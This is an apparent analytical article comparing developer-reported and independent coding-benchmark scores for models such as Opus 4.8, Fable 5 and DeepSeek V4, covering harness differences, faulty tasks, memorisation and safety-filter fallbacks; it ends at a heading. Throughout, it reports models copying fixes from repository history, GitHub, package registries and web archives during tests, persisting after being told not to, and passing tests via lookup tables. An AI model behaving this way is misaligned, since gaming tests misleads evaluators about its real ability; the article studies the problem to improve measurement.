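The auditor judged 63% of Opus 4.8's passes to be copies, but its sealed score was only 14.1 points lower. Its original score of 87.1% means about 637 passes, of which about 401 were judged to be copies. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its sealed score would have been about 32%. Instead it passed about 534 tasks, a net loss of 103. Assuming its other results stayed about the same, it solved roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks when it had to solve them itself.

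Dan and colleagues similarly found, while repairing SWE-Bench Pro, that an unnamed frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or 68%. The other 114 account for 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, close to the drop in Opus 4.8's score in Cursor's test.

### What explains the 17.9 points

Sealing removed 14.1 points of the gap and left 3.8. Copying is the obvious explanation for most of the 14.1 points, but Cursor's restrictions also blocked online documentation and other help that a programmer could fairly use, and some of the lost passes may have depended on that help.

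The remaining 3.8 points could come from differences in the harnesses, time limits or instructions that Anthropic and Cursor used. Jain notes that the model copied more when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Some copying may also have continued, because a package registry can hold a later release of the project the model is supposed to repair.

Chance probably doesn't account for all of the remaining gap. Jain does not give the number of attempts per task. If Cursor made only one, and rerun noise is as large as the DeepSWE estimate assumed, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, a third of the gap.

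### What Anthropic did about copied answers

Anthropic has published little about this. In the SWE-bench section of the Opus 4.8 system card, it says it averaged five trials at maximum effort. It describes SWE-Bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage", which is wrong for the 731 public tasks. It also refers readers to its screening for memorised answers, but that covers what a model learned in training, not what it looks up during a test. Anthropic does not name the harness in that section or say whether the model had access to the network or later repository history.

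The best available evidence is indirect and comes from comparing Anthropic's scores with both of Cursor's. SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages, provides two more comparisons.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic | Cursor, standard | Cursor, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 84.4% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
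| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 80.5% |

Anthropic's score is closer to the sealed one in all three rows, and for Opus 4.7 the two are the same to a tenth of a point. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic blocked the same routes to the answers, or that its setup made the models unlikely to use them. But a harness that suited the models less well could also have produced these scores, even with some copying. If Anthropic did seal its test environment, its lower score left out passes that came from copied answers, and it would be misleading to say that it underreported the model's ability.

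At least one other developer made such a correction. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes the same leak in the official SWE-bench containers. Xiaomi switched to the newest version for its evaluations, while Cursor was using copies that predated the maintainers' fix. If a developer uses corrected containers and an outside tester uses old ones, the outside tester will get a higher score even if both run the test in good faith.

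### How often other models copy

Datacurve had found copying by earlier Opus models when it launched DeepSWE in May. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve reviewed a sample of SWE-Bench Pro attempts and classed more than 12% of those by Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 as copied from the repository history. Datacurve had a reason to publicise the problem because it was promoting a rival benchmark, but Cursor and others have since found the same behaviour.

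Accounts of Datacurve's results differ on what the 18% and 25% figures measure. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that copied answers made up about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Opus 4.6's. A summary of James Shi's conference talk by AI Engineer (2026) gives the same figures as rates of attempted copying, alongside about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models.

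Anthropic's reported scores give some support to the first reading. If copied passes were 12% of all Opus 4.7's attempts and 18% of its successful ones, the model passed about 67% of its attempts, near the 64.3% Anthropic reported. The same calculation gives 48% for Opus 4.6, near the reported 53.4%.

Datacurve's figures suggest that Opus 4.6 copied a quarter of its passing solutions, but its score fell by less than a point when Cursor sealed the environment. It may have been able to solve nearly all of those tasks without copying, or it may have copied less in Cursor's setup. Copying seems to vary a great deal with the setup. In Liu and Han's early runs on SWE-bench Verified with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models usually fetched the published fix, but Claude models did so in only 4 of 445 attempts. Dan and colleagues found that Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts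 on their repaired benchmark when the network was open.

So a tester can't correct for copying by subtracting a fixed number of points for each model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) used one harness to test eight models on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after removing the later repository history. None of the scores rose. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points, nearly twice its loss at maximum effort in Cursor's test, even though Cursor had also restricted the network. Kimi 2.6's score fell by 5.0 points and a small Qwen model's by 2.0.

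*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 21.5 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro once testers blocked copying. Dan and colleagues, who also discuss that experiment, add that 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Random variation between runs would have produced far more balanced numbers.

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how the AI developer Poolside ran into the problem while training Laguna M.1. One Monday, staff found that a training run had gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over the weekend. Its new score of roughly 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The staff were suspicious because the model had not improved in the same way on other benchmarks, and they soon traced the jump to answers in the repository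 history.

Poolside was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its work succeeds, so a copied fix that passes the tests is rewarded just as solving the problem is. Even with the later history removed, the model looked for the original projects on GitHub and then tried package registries and web archives. When Poolside added an instruction not to copy solutions, the model copied less often but did not stop.

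If Poolside had published the 64%, a careful outside tester would probably have measured a lower score, and the gap would have been negative. The same leak inflates whichever score comes from the unsealed environment, and for Opus 4.8 that was the outside tester's score.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The change helped OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 overtake Claude Code with Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's coding index.

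### Broken tasks and the 87.1% score

SWE-Bench Pro also has faulty tasks, which are a separate reason to doubt the 87.1%. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026, when it dropped SWE-bench Verified. In July it withdrew the recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and previous attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks twice. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests before a researcher made the final decision, and this identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and identified 249, or 34.1%. The engineers' judgments about the type of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

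Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail, while one that copied the original fix would pass.

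OpenAI had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark, since its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% in Anthropic's comparison table, more than ten points behind Opus 4.8. But Dan and colleagues, most of whom work for Scale AI, later revised the benchmark and confirmed that the faults were widespread.

The audit makes it possible to calculate how many broken tasks Opus 4.8 must have passed in Cursor's standard harness. By the count of 200, the benchmark has 531 sound tasks. Even if the model solved every one of them, it would still need more passes to reach 637:

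637 − (731 − 200) = 106.

A score of 87.1% requires passing at least 106 of the 200 broken tasks. If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, the minimum is 155. The sealed score of 73.0% requires passing only 3 of the 200, and Anthropic's 69.2% requires none.

Copying would explain this well, because the original fix contains any unstated details that a strict test requires. But the calculation doesn't prove that the model copied anything, because a task can be broken and still be easy to pass. The agent-assisted review classified 4.1% of the benchmark, or about 30 tasks, as having lenient tests. If Opus 4.8 passed all of those legitimately, it still had to pass at least 76 of the other 170 broken tasks. It might have passed some of them by following conventions in the surrounding code or by remembering the original fix from training, since a strict test doesn't reject every correct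 solution.

Lenient tests may also be more common than OpenAI's reviewers thought. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro and found incorrect fixes that passed the tests on 23 of them. One submission was little more than a table of the inputs the tests used. The researchers were looking for such loopholes, so the result does not show that models normally pass this way. But it weakens any argument that treats a pass on a faulty task as a sign of copying. Cursor's transcripts and rerun are much stronger evidence of copying.

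The broken tasks also affect what Anthropic's score means. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. Anthropic's 69.2% falls between the two, so many of Opus 4.8's failures may be due to faults in the benchmark. On the repaired version, with network access limited to the model itself, Dan and colleagues measured Opus 5 at 99.4%, and even the much weaker Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2%. Those are different models on a partly different set of tasks, and some may have memorised the fixes. But a model that scores around 70% on the original benchmark could easily be solving nearly every task that can fairly be solved.

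### Outside scores below the developer's

Other outside tests of SWE-Bench Pro have produced lower scores than the developers reported. Scale AI ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard harness called SWE-agent, with a 250-turn limit and no cost limit, and measured 45.9%, while Anthropic had reported 51.6%. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does not sell models, got 51.4% with Terminus-2, a simple harness that works through a command line.

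*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also describes how CAIS hid the repository history and blocked GitHub, so CAIS's higher score for Opus 4.5 can't come from the easiest forms of copying. According to CAIS, the original SWE-agent setup left the later history in place. Scale's run may well have given the model more access to the answers and still produced the lower score, because a leak raises a score only if the model uses it.

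| Model | Developer's score | Outside score | Tester and harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 45.9% | Scale AI, SWE-agent | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | CAIS, Terminus-2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 51.9% | Scale AI, mini-SWE-agent | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | CAIS, Terminus-2 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | CAIS, Terminus-2 | −7.2 |
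| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | CAIS, Codex | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 59.1% | Scale AI, mini-SWE-agent | +1.4 |

The two testers' scores differed by 5.5 points on Opus 4.5 and by 8.6 on GPT-5.4 when CAIS used Terminus-2. The harness can matter even more for smaller models. CAIS measured GPT-5.4 nano at 37.4% with Terminus-2 and 52.1% with Codex, while OpenAI reported 52.4%. Someone who saw only the Terminus-2 result could have concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated by 15 points.

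Ordinary differences between test setups can produce a gap the size of the 3.8 points that remain for Opus 4.8. CAIS's score for Opus 4.6 was 3.3 points above Anthropic's in an environment that blocked the main routes to the answers, and Scale's score for the same model was 1.5 points below Anthropic's. None of the gaps in the table comes close to the 17.9 points that Cursor measured before it sealed the environment.

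## SWE-bench Verified: when outside scores caught up with reported ones

SWE-bench Verified has a longer record of outside scores because Vals AI ran it on new models with mini-SWE-agent until September 2026. For most models released in late 2025, Vals AI's scores were four to seven points below the developers' own. For Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5, they were equal or slightly higher.

### Ten models in order of release

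| Released | Model | Reported score | Vals AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | −7.2 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | −6.5 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% | −4.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 75.8% | −4.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% | −2.6 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% | −1.8 |
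| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% | −5.6 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |

The reported scores are the developers' own. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Opus 4.8* reproduces the system card table with the scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Digital Applied (2026) quotes the 95% score from the Fable 5 card. There's An AI For That, a directory that records self-reported scores with their dates, lists the scores for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

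Sources give different scores for Opus 5. Anthropic reported 96.0% in its July system card, averaged over five trials, which makes the gap +1.0. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on a rival model, lists 92.2%, which would make the gap +4.8, but it cites no source for that number. Its figures for Opus 5 may be low, since it also lists the model at 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Vals AI (2026) measured 84.6%.

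Outside scores caught up with reported ones, but there is no good evidence that they went ahead, because the one-point gap for Opus 5 is too small to mean much. Vals AI seems to have run each task once, since every score in its table is a multiple of 0.2%, or one task in 500. Its error estimates fit that too, since the ±1.90 in Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking)* (2025) is what the shortcut formula gives for 76.4% on 500 attempts. One point is therefore five tasks, which is about 1.2 standard errors of the difference by the shortcut formula, or 1.6 if only half of the formula's variance is rerun noise. The 7.2-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 is more than three standard errors even by the shortcut formula.

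A second neutral tester, the SWE-bench team, found similar shortfalls early on. In February 2026 it ran its own mini-SWE-agent on current models, and *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the results. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, Opus 4.6 75.6%, and GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both 72.8%, all four to seven points below the reported scores. Across the ten models listed, the team's scores and Vals AI's differ by at most 3.4 points, and by less than one point on average. Vals AI's machines therefore did not cause the early shortfall, but both testers used the same harness, so any weakness in it would affect both sets of scores.

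The clearest change came between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were released six weeks apart. The score Anthropic reported rose by 1.0 point, while the score Vals AI measured rose by 6.6. Reasoning effort can't explain why Vals AI's score for Opus 4.7 was lower than Anthropic's, because *Claude Opus 4.7* (Vals AI, 2026) shows that Vals AI ran the model at maximum effort, which is also Anthropic's standard setting.

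The gap was bound to narrow somewhat as scores approached 100%, because there was less room for the scores to differ. Comparing failure rates adjusts for this. Vals AI's failure rate for Sonnet 4.5 was 1.3 times Anthropic's (30.0% against 22.8%), and for Opus 4.7 it was 1.45 times. If the ratio had stayed at 1.3, Vals AI would have measured Opus 4.8 at about 85.2% and Opus 5 at about 94.8%. Its actual scores were 3.4 and 2.2 points higher, so the gap narrowed by more than the limited room explains.

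The last three models in the table are all from Anthropic. OpenAI had already dropped the benchmark, so there is no OpenAI-reported score to compare with the 96.2% that Vals AI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may have closed only for Anthropic.

### The apparent gaps for Chinese models

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, appear to have far larger positive gaps, but checking the versions and sources shows that neither gap is valid. *Apodex 1.1* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 80.6% and Kimi K3 at 80.8%, while Vals AI measured 96.4% and 93.4%.

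The 80.6% is DeepSeek's score for the preview of V4 Pro it released in April, according to a copy of its results table in *DeepSeek V4*. Vals AI's 96.4% is for the version of August 13, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026). The August version is much more capable than the preview. DeepSeek reports that it scores 62.7% on DeepSWE, up from 12.8%. The full list of ten benchmarks for the August version, reproduced in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), doesn't include SWE-bench Verified, so there is no reported score to compare with Vals AI's 96.4%. Vals AI had also tested the earlier release, which it calls DeepSeek V4, and got 77.4%, 3.2 points less than DeepSeek reported.

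Kimi K3's 80.8% has no clear origin. Moonshot's model card, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, covers nine coding benchmarks but not SWE-bench Verified. The number equals Anthropic's reported score for Opus 4.6, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column. Kimi K3's two scores on DeepSWE nearly match. Moonshot reports 67.5% with its own harness, Kimi Code, and cites 67.3% from Datacurve's leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent.

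With the versions matched, every gap that remains is negative.

| Model | Reported score | Vals AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% | −6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | 76.2% | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 80.6% | 77.4% | −3.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% | −11.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 80.5% | 75.0% | −5.5 |
| Kimi K3 | None on the model card | 93.4% | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | None in the results list | 96.4% | Unknown |

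The reported scores for the Qwen model and MiniMax M2.5 are in the directory There's An AI For That. The reported score for MiniMax M3 is on llm-stats, which tracks figures that developers publish. DeepSeek's April table includes Kimi K2.6.

In the two tables, nine models released between November 2025 and June 2026 have reported scores between 80.0% and 80.9%, while Vals AI's scores for the same models range from 68.8% to 78.8%. The reported scores may be so close because developers kept adjusting their setups until a new model matched the leaders, or published a score only when it did. A shared limit in the benchmark could also cap scores near 80%, but it would not explain why the scores vary more when one tester runs all the models.

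DeepSeek's August version also shows that outside scores did not catch up on every benchmark. DeepSeek reports 87.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the minimal mode of its own harness. Vals AI measured 54.7% over three full trials, 33.2 points lower. A gap that large suggests that the model did not work well with Vals AI's setup for that test. In the same month, Vals AI ranked the model second of 82 on SWE-bench Verified.

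### Whether newer models need less help from the harness

Three things could have brought the scores together. Newer models may depend less on a good harness, testers may have improved their setups, or the models may have memorised the answers.

If a bare command line held older models back, a fuller harness should bring their scores up to the reported ones, and for Sonnet 4.5 it nearly does. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* collects results from February 2026 for the same models in several harnesses. Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.4% with mini-SWE-agent, 74.6% with OpenHands and 76.0% with SWE-agent, the older and more elaborate harness from the same family as mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic reported 77.2%, which is 1.2 points above the best of these.

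Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 77.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 78.2% with SWE-agent. Using the plainer mini-SWE-agent lowered its score by only 0.4 points, compared with 7.6 for Sonnet 4.5, as one would expect if newer models need less help from the harness. But the choice of harness leaves most of Opus 4.5's shortfall unexplained, because even its best result, 79.0% with OpenHands, is below the 80.9% that Anthropic reported.

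*JFinBench* (2026) offers more recent evidence from a different subject, Japanese financial certification exams. It ran models three times each in mini-SWE-agent, in another simple harness and, where possible, in the developer's own product. Fable 5 scored 96.3% with mini-SWE-agent and 91.9% with Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 97.0% with Codex. Fable 5 therefore did better with mini-SWE-agent than in its developer's product, and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in both.

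Not every strong model follows this pattern, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.9% in Kimi Code but 84.9% with mini-SWE-agent, and Mistral Large 4 lost ten points in the same comparison. How well a model works with a bare command line seems to depend on how its developer trained it as well as on how capable it is. That would be consistent with the gap closing for Anthropic in May 2026 while Qwen 3.7 Max, released eight days before Opus 4.8, still scored 11.6 points below its developer's figure.

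OpenAI's models from late 2025 fit this pattern less well. Epoch AI gives models more tools than mini-SWE-agent does, yet it measured GPT-5.1 at 68% and GPT-5.2 at 74%, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*. Both scores are slightly lower than Vals AI's. gu-log attributes the eight-point gap between Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.1 and OpenAI's 76.3% to the harness. Two total scores aren't enough to establish that, and the extra tools evidently didn't close the gap.

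### Whether testers improved their setups

Those scores already came from the setup Epoch AI introduced on February 12, 2026, in the overhaul that raised its scores. The new setup lets a model run shell commands, as mini-SWE-agent does, and adds two file-editing tools, one based on Anthropic's text editor design and the other on OpenAI's patch format. Epoch AI chose them because they belong to the two leading programming interfaces for coding models and many other developers have adopted them. A model trained with one of these tools is less likely to waste steps on malformed edits.

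Other parts of the setup prevent failures that have little to do with coding skill. After each turn, the harness shows the model how many tokens it has left. If the model exceeds the limit, the harness makes it submit whatever it has, so a nearly finished repair can still pass. The instructions also prohibit modifying the tests. Without that rule, a model might rename a method and update the visible tests to match. The code would work but fail the hidden tests, which use the old name.

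A day after the overhaul, Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex as alternative harnesses and fixed an error in how it counted reasoning tokens for Google's models. It did not expect either change to affect existing scores.

The overhaul raised scores, so the tester must have partly caused some of the earlier negative gaps. The overhaul can't have changed Vals AI's scores, because Vals AI runs its own tests. Vals AI may have made improvements too, and it does not list which version of mini-SWE-agent produced each score.

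But a better setup should raise the score of every model tested after the change. Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 came out within weeks of Opus 4.8, and Vals AI measured them 11.6 and 5.5 points below their reported scores. A general improvement at Vals AI could explain this only if it came just before Opus 4.8 and the two Chinese developers overstated their scores by more than Anthropic did. That is possible, but a change in the models themselves is a simpler explanation.

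### What OpenAI's audit implies about memorised answers

Memorization is harder to rule out, especially since 231 of the 500 tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Any large model's training data will include a lot of Django's code and release notes.

OpenAI examined the problem in the audit it published on February 23, 2026. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark was at fault. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

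About 49 of the 82 tasks have tests so narrow that they accept only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. Another 26 have tests that are too wide. One SymPy task describes a single bug in a function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the original programmer fixed at the same time. The remaining seven have other faults.

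The 59.4% is a share of the tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If nobody could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

Every reported and outside score in the first table from before April 2026 is below that limit. Then Anthropic reported 87.6% for Opus 4.7, and by July Vals AI had measured 97.0% for Opus 5. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the faulty ones, Opus 5 passed at least

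82 − 15 = 67

faulty tasks. Anthropic's own 96.0% implies at least 62. The minimum is 64 for DeepSeek's August model and 25 for Opus 4.8.

The models may have memorized the answers to many of the 67 tasks, but the calculation doesn't establish this, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty task without having memorized the answer, as on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 did not solve in all 64 runs, including tasks that it solved in some of them. A model can also guess the name that a narrow test requires. For example, a programmer who saw a function called `get_visibility` in pylint's code might well call a new one `get_annotation`.

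Wide tests may even suit the newest models. Anthropic found that at high effort levels Opus 5 tends to make more changes than a task requires, which lowered its FrontierCode score. On the SymPy task, the same habit could lead it to fix the two bugs that the issue doesn't mention. Even if Opus 5 passed all 33 of the faulty tasks with wide tests or other faults without relying on memory, it would still have had to pass at least 34 of the 49 with narrow tests, and lucky guesses at names seem unlikely to account for that many.

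Vals AI runs the tasks in isolated cloud sandboxes but does not say whether it blocks network access or removes later repository history. The models it tested may therefore also have found and copied some fixes during the test, as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's test.

OpenAI has more direct evidence that models remember parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not explicitly request. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. It may have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the effect on its score is the same. With a score of 80.0%, GPT-5.2 could in theory have failed every faulty task, so the true number of faulty tasks a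 model passes can be far above the minimum implied by its score.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to get them to recite the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method in an astronomy library and repeated, word for word, a comment from the deleted code. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's text and fix from its ID number alone. OpenAI published examples but no count of how many tasks each model could recite, so nobody can calculate how many points recall added to each model's score.

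OpenAI also urged other developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The advice suited OpenAI, since Anthropic's Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 0.9 points at the time. But OpenAI was also criticising its own work. It had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove this kind of faulty task, and had three experts review each of the 1,699 candidates.

A comparison with DeepSWE, whose tasks have no published fixes to remember, gives some idea of how much the scores reflect besides coding skill.

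| Model | DeepSWE | SWE-bench Verified (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | 96.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.0% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 62.7% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July) | 54.4% | 88.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.2% | 82.8% |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 are practically level on the new tasks, but on SWE-bench Verified they are 10.8 points apart. GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.5 on the old tasks and trails it by more than 20 points on the new ones. The harness can't account for the first difference, because mini-SWE-agent produced all four scores. Memory could, if Kimi K3's training data covered the twelve Python projects more thoroughly. So could a lower effort setting, since Vals AI normally uses each provider's default and may have run GPT-5.5 below the extra-high effort behind its DeepSWE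 score. (The DeepSWE scores for GLM-5.2 and the two DeepSeek models come from their developers.)

Vals AI's breakdown by difficulty also suggests that DeepSeek's August version may have remembered fixes. Human annotators had estimated that 45 of the 500 tasks would take an engineer more than an hour. DeepSeek's earlier V4 solved about 19 of them. The August version solved all 45 but failed 18 of the 455 shorter tasks. Long tasks should be harder for a model that works out every fix than for one that remembers them, and Opus 4.8 did do worse on them, scoring 93% on the shortest tasks and 74% on those of one to four hours. The August version's results could also mean that it can solve every fair task and fails only where the tests are faulty. But o3 probably struggled with many of the long tasks, so some of the 45 are likely to be among the 82 with faults, and the August version passed those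 too.

Even if memory raised these scores a lot, it alone would not have closed the gap, because it raises the developer's score too. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 could recite fixes in OpenAI's test, and Vals AI still measured both more than four points below their reported scores. Memory could narrow the gap indirectly. A model that has memorized which file to change does not need good search tools to find it, so a plain harness lowers its score less. A tester could check this by comparing two harnesses on tasks whose fixes a model can recite and on the other tasks. If memory is responsible, the choice of harness should affect scores only on the other tasks.

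## Claude Fable 5 and 5.1: safety filters and changing versions

When a safety filter blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, an older Claude Opus model may finish the task, so part of Fable's score can come from Opus. Testers disagree about how to count these results. Anthropic also changes the filters after release, so two testers who run "Claude Fable 5" a month apart, in the same harness and at the same effort, can be testing systems with different filters.

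### One model in two forms

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra filters. Anthropic's launch post describes the filters as separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Another filter covers work on building frontier language models.

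Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. This affects coding benchmarks because ordinary programming can look like hacking. An engineer investigating why a server keeps crashing may read its logs, inspect running programs and send it odd inputs, and an attacker may do the same.

When a safety filter blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 takes over and the user gets a notice. Through the API, the programming interface that most testers use, a blocked request fails unless the tester has switched on a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who didn't search the logs could easily credit Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

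Blocks often come partway through a task. When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis, most refusals on several benchmarks came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands. A fallback model then has to take over a half-finished task, and if there is no fallback, the work is lost.

### What the filters cost on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, some about security. In its June system card, Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, both at high effort in mini-SWE-agent with five attempts per task. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safety filter blocked the model and Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own.

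If the two forms did equally well on the attempts that no filter touched, the whole difference comes from the other 20.9%. On those attempts, the switch to Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate by

(88.0 − 84.3) / 0.209 ≈ 18 points.

That is much more than the 5.3 points by which Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 on the full benchmark. Mythos 5's advantage may be largest on security tasks, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over halfway. Much of it could also be chance, because the 3.7-point difference between the two forms has a standard error of about two points.

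The filters make little difference to scores on ordinary bug fixes. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80%, and they were half a point apart on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic says the filters trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so Terminal-Bench 2.1 triggers them at least four times as often as normal use.

The September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share their weights. Anthropic adjusted the filters to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but Fable 5.1 still scored lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 55.8% compared to 60.9%.

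### Three ways to count a fallback

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores under two rules for tasks that used a fallback model. The main scores count a task as solved if the final work passes, even if Opus 5 or Opus 4.8 did some of it. The stricter scores count every task that used a fallback as a failure. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate a third score that leaves those tasks out.

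| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 267 | 262 |
| Attempts that used a fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Score if the fallback's work counts | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score if those attempts count as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score if those attempts are left out | 86.5% | 41.8% |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Nearly three-quarters of attempts on that benchmark used a fallback, so the choice of rule for scoring those attempts can almost quadruple the score.

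Each rule has a drawback. Counting what the fallback did credits Fable with another model's work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 16 of the 23 attempts that used a fallback passed, and the totals don't show how many Fable 5.1 would have passed alone.

Leaving out the attempts that used a fallback model changes the test. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 SRE Bench attempts it handled alone (42%), but only 32 of the 195 attempts with a fallback passed (16%). The fallback models may be weaker, but the blocked tasks may also be harder. One remedy is to compare rival models on the same reduced set of tasks, as Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, did with Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks. With the fallback's tasks included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%.

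The strict rule can fail a run because the fallback handled just a few turns. On ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. This is similar enough to a hacker's work that Anthropic published no score for Fable 5 in June. When Anthropic later used the benchmark to compare teams of Fable 5.1 agents with a single agent, the fallback took over at least once in 72% of the runs but handled fewer than 1% of all turns. The strict rule would count that 72% of runs as failures.

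### How these scores compare with Anthropic's

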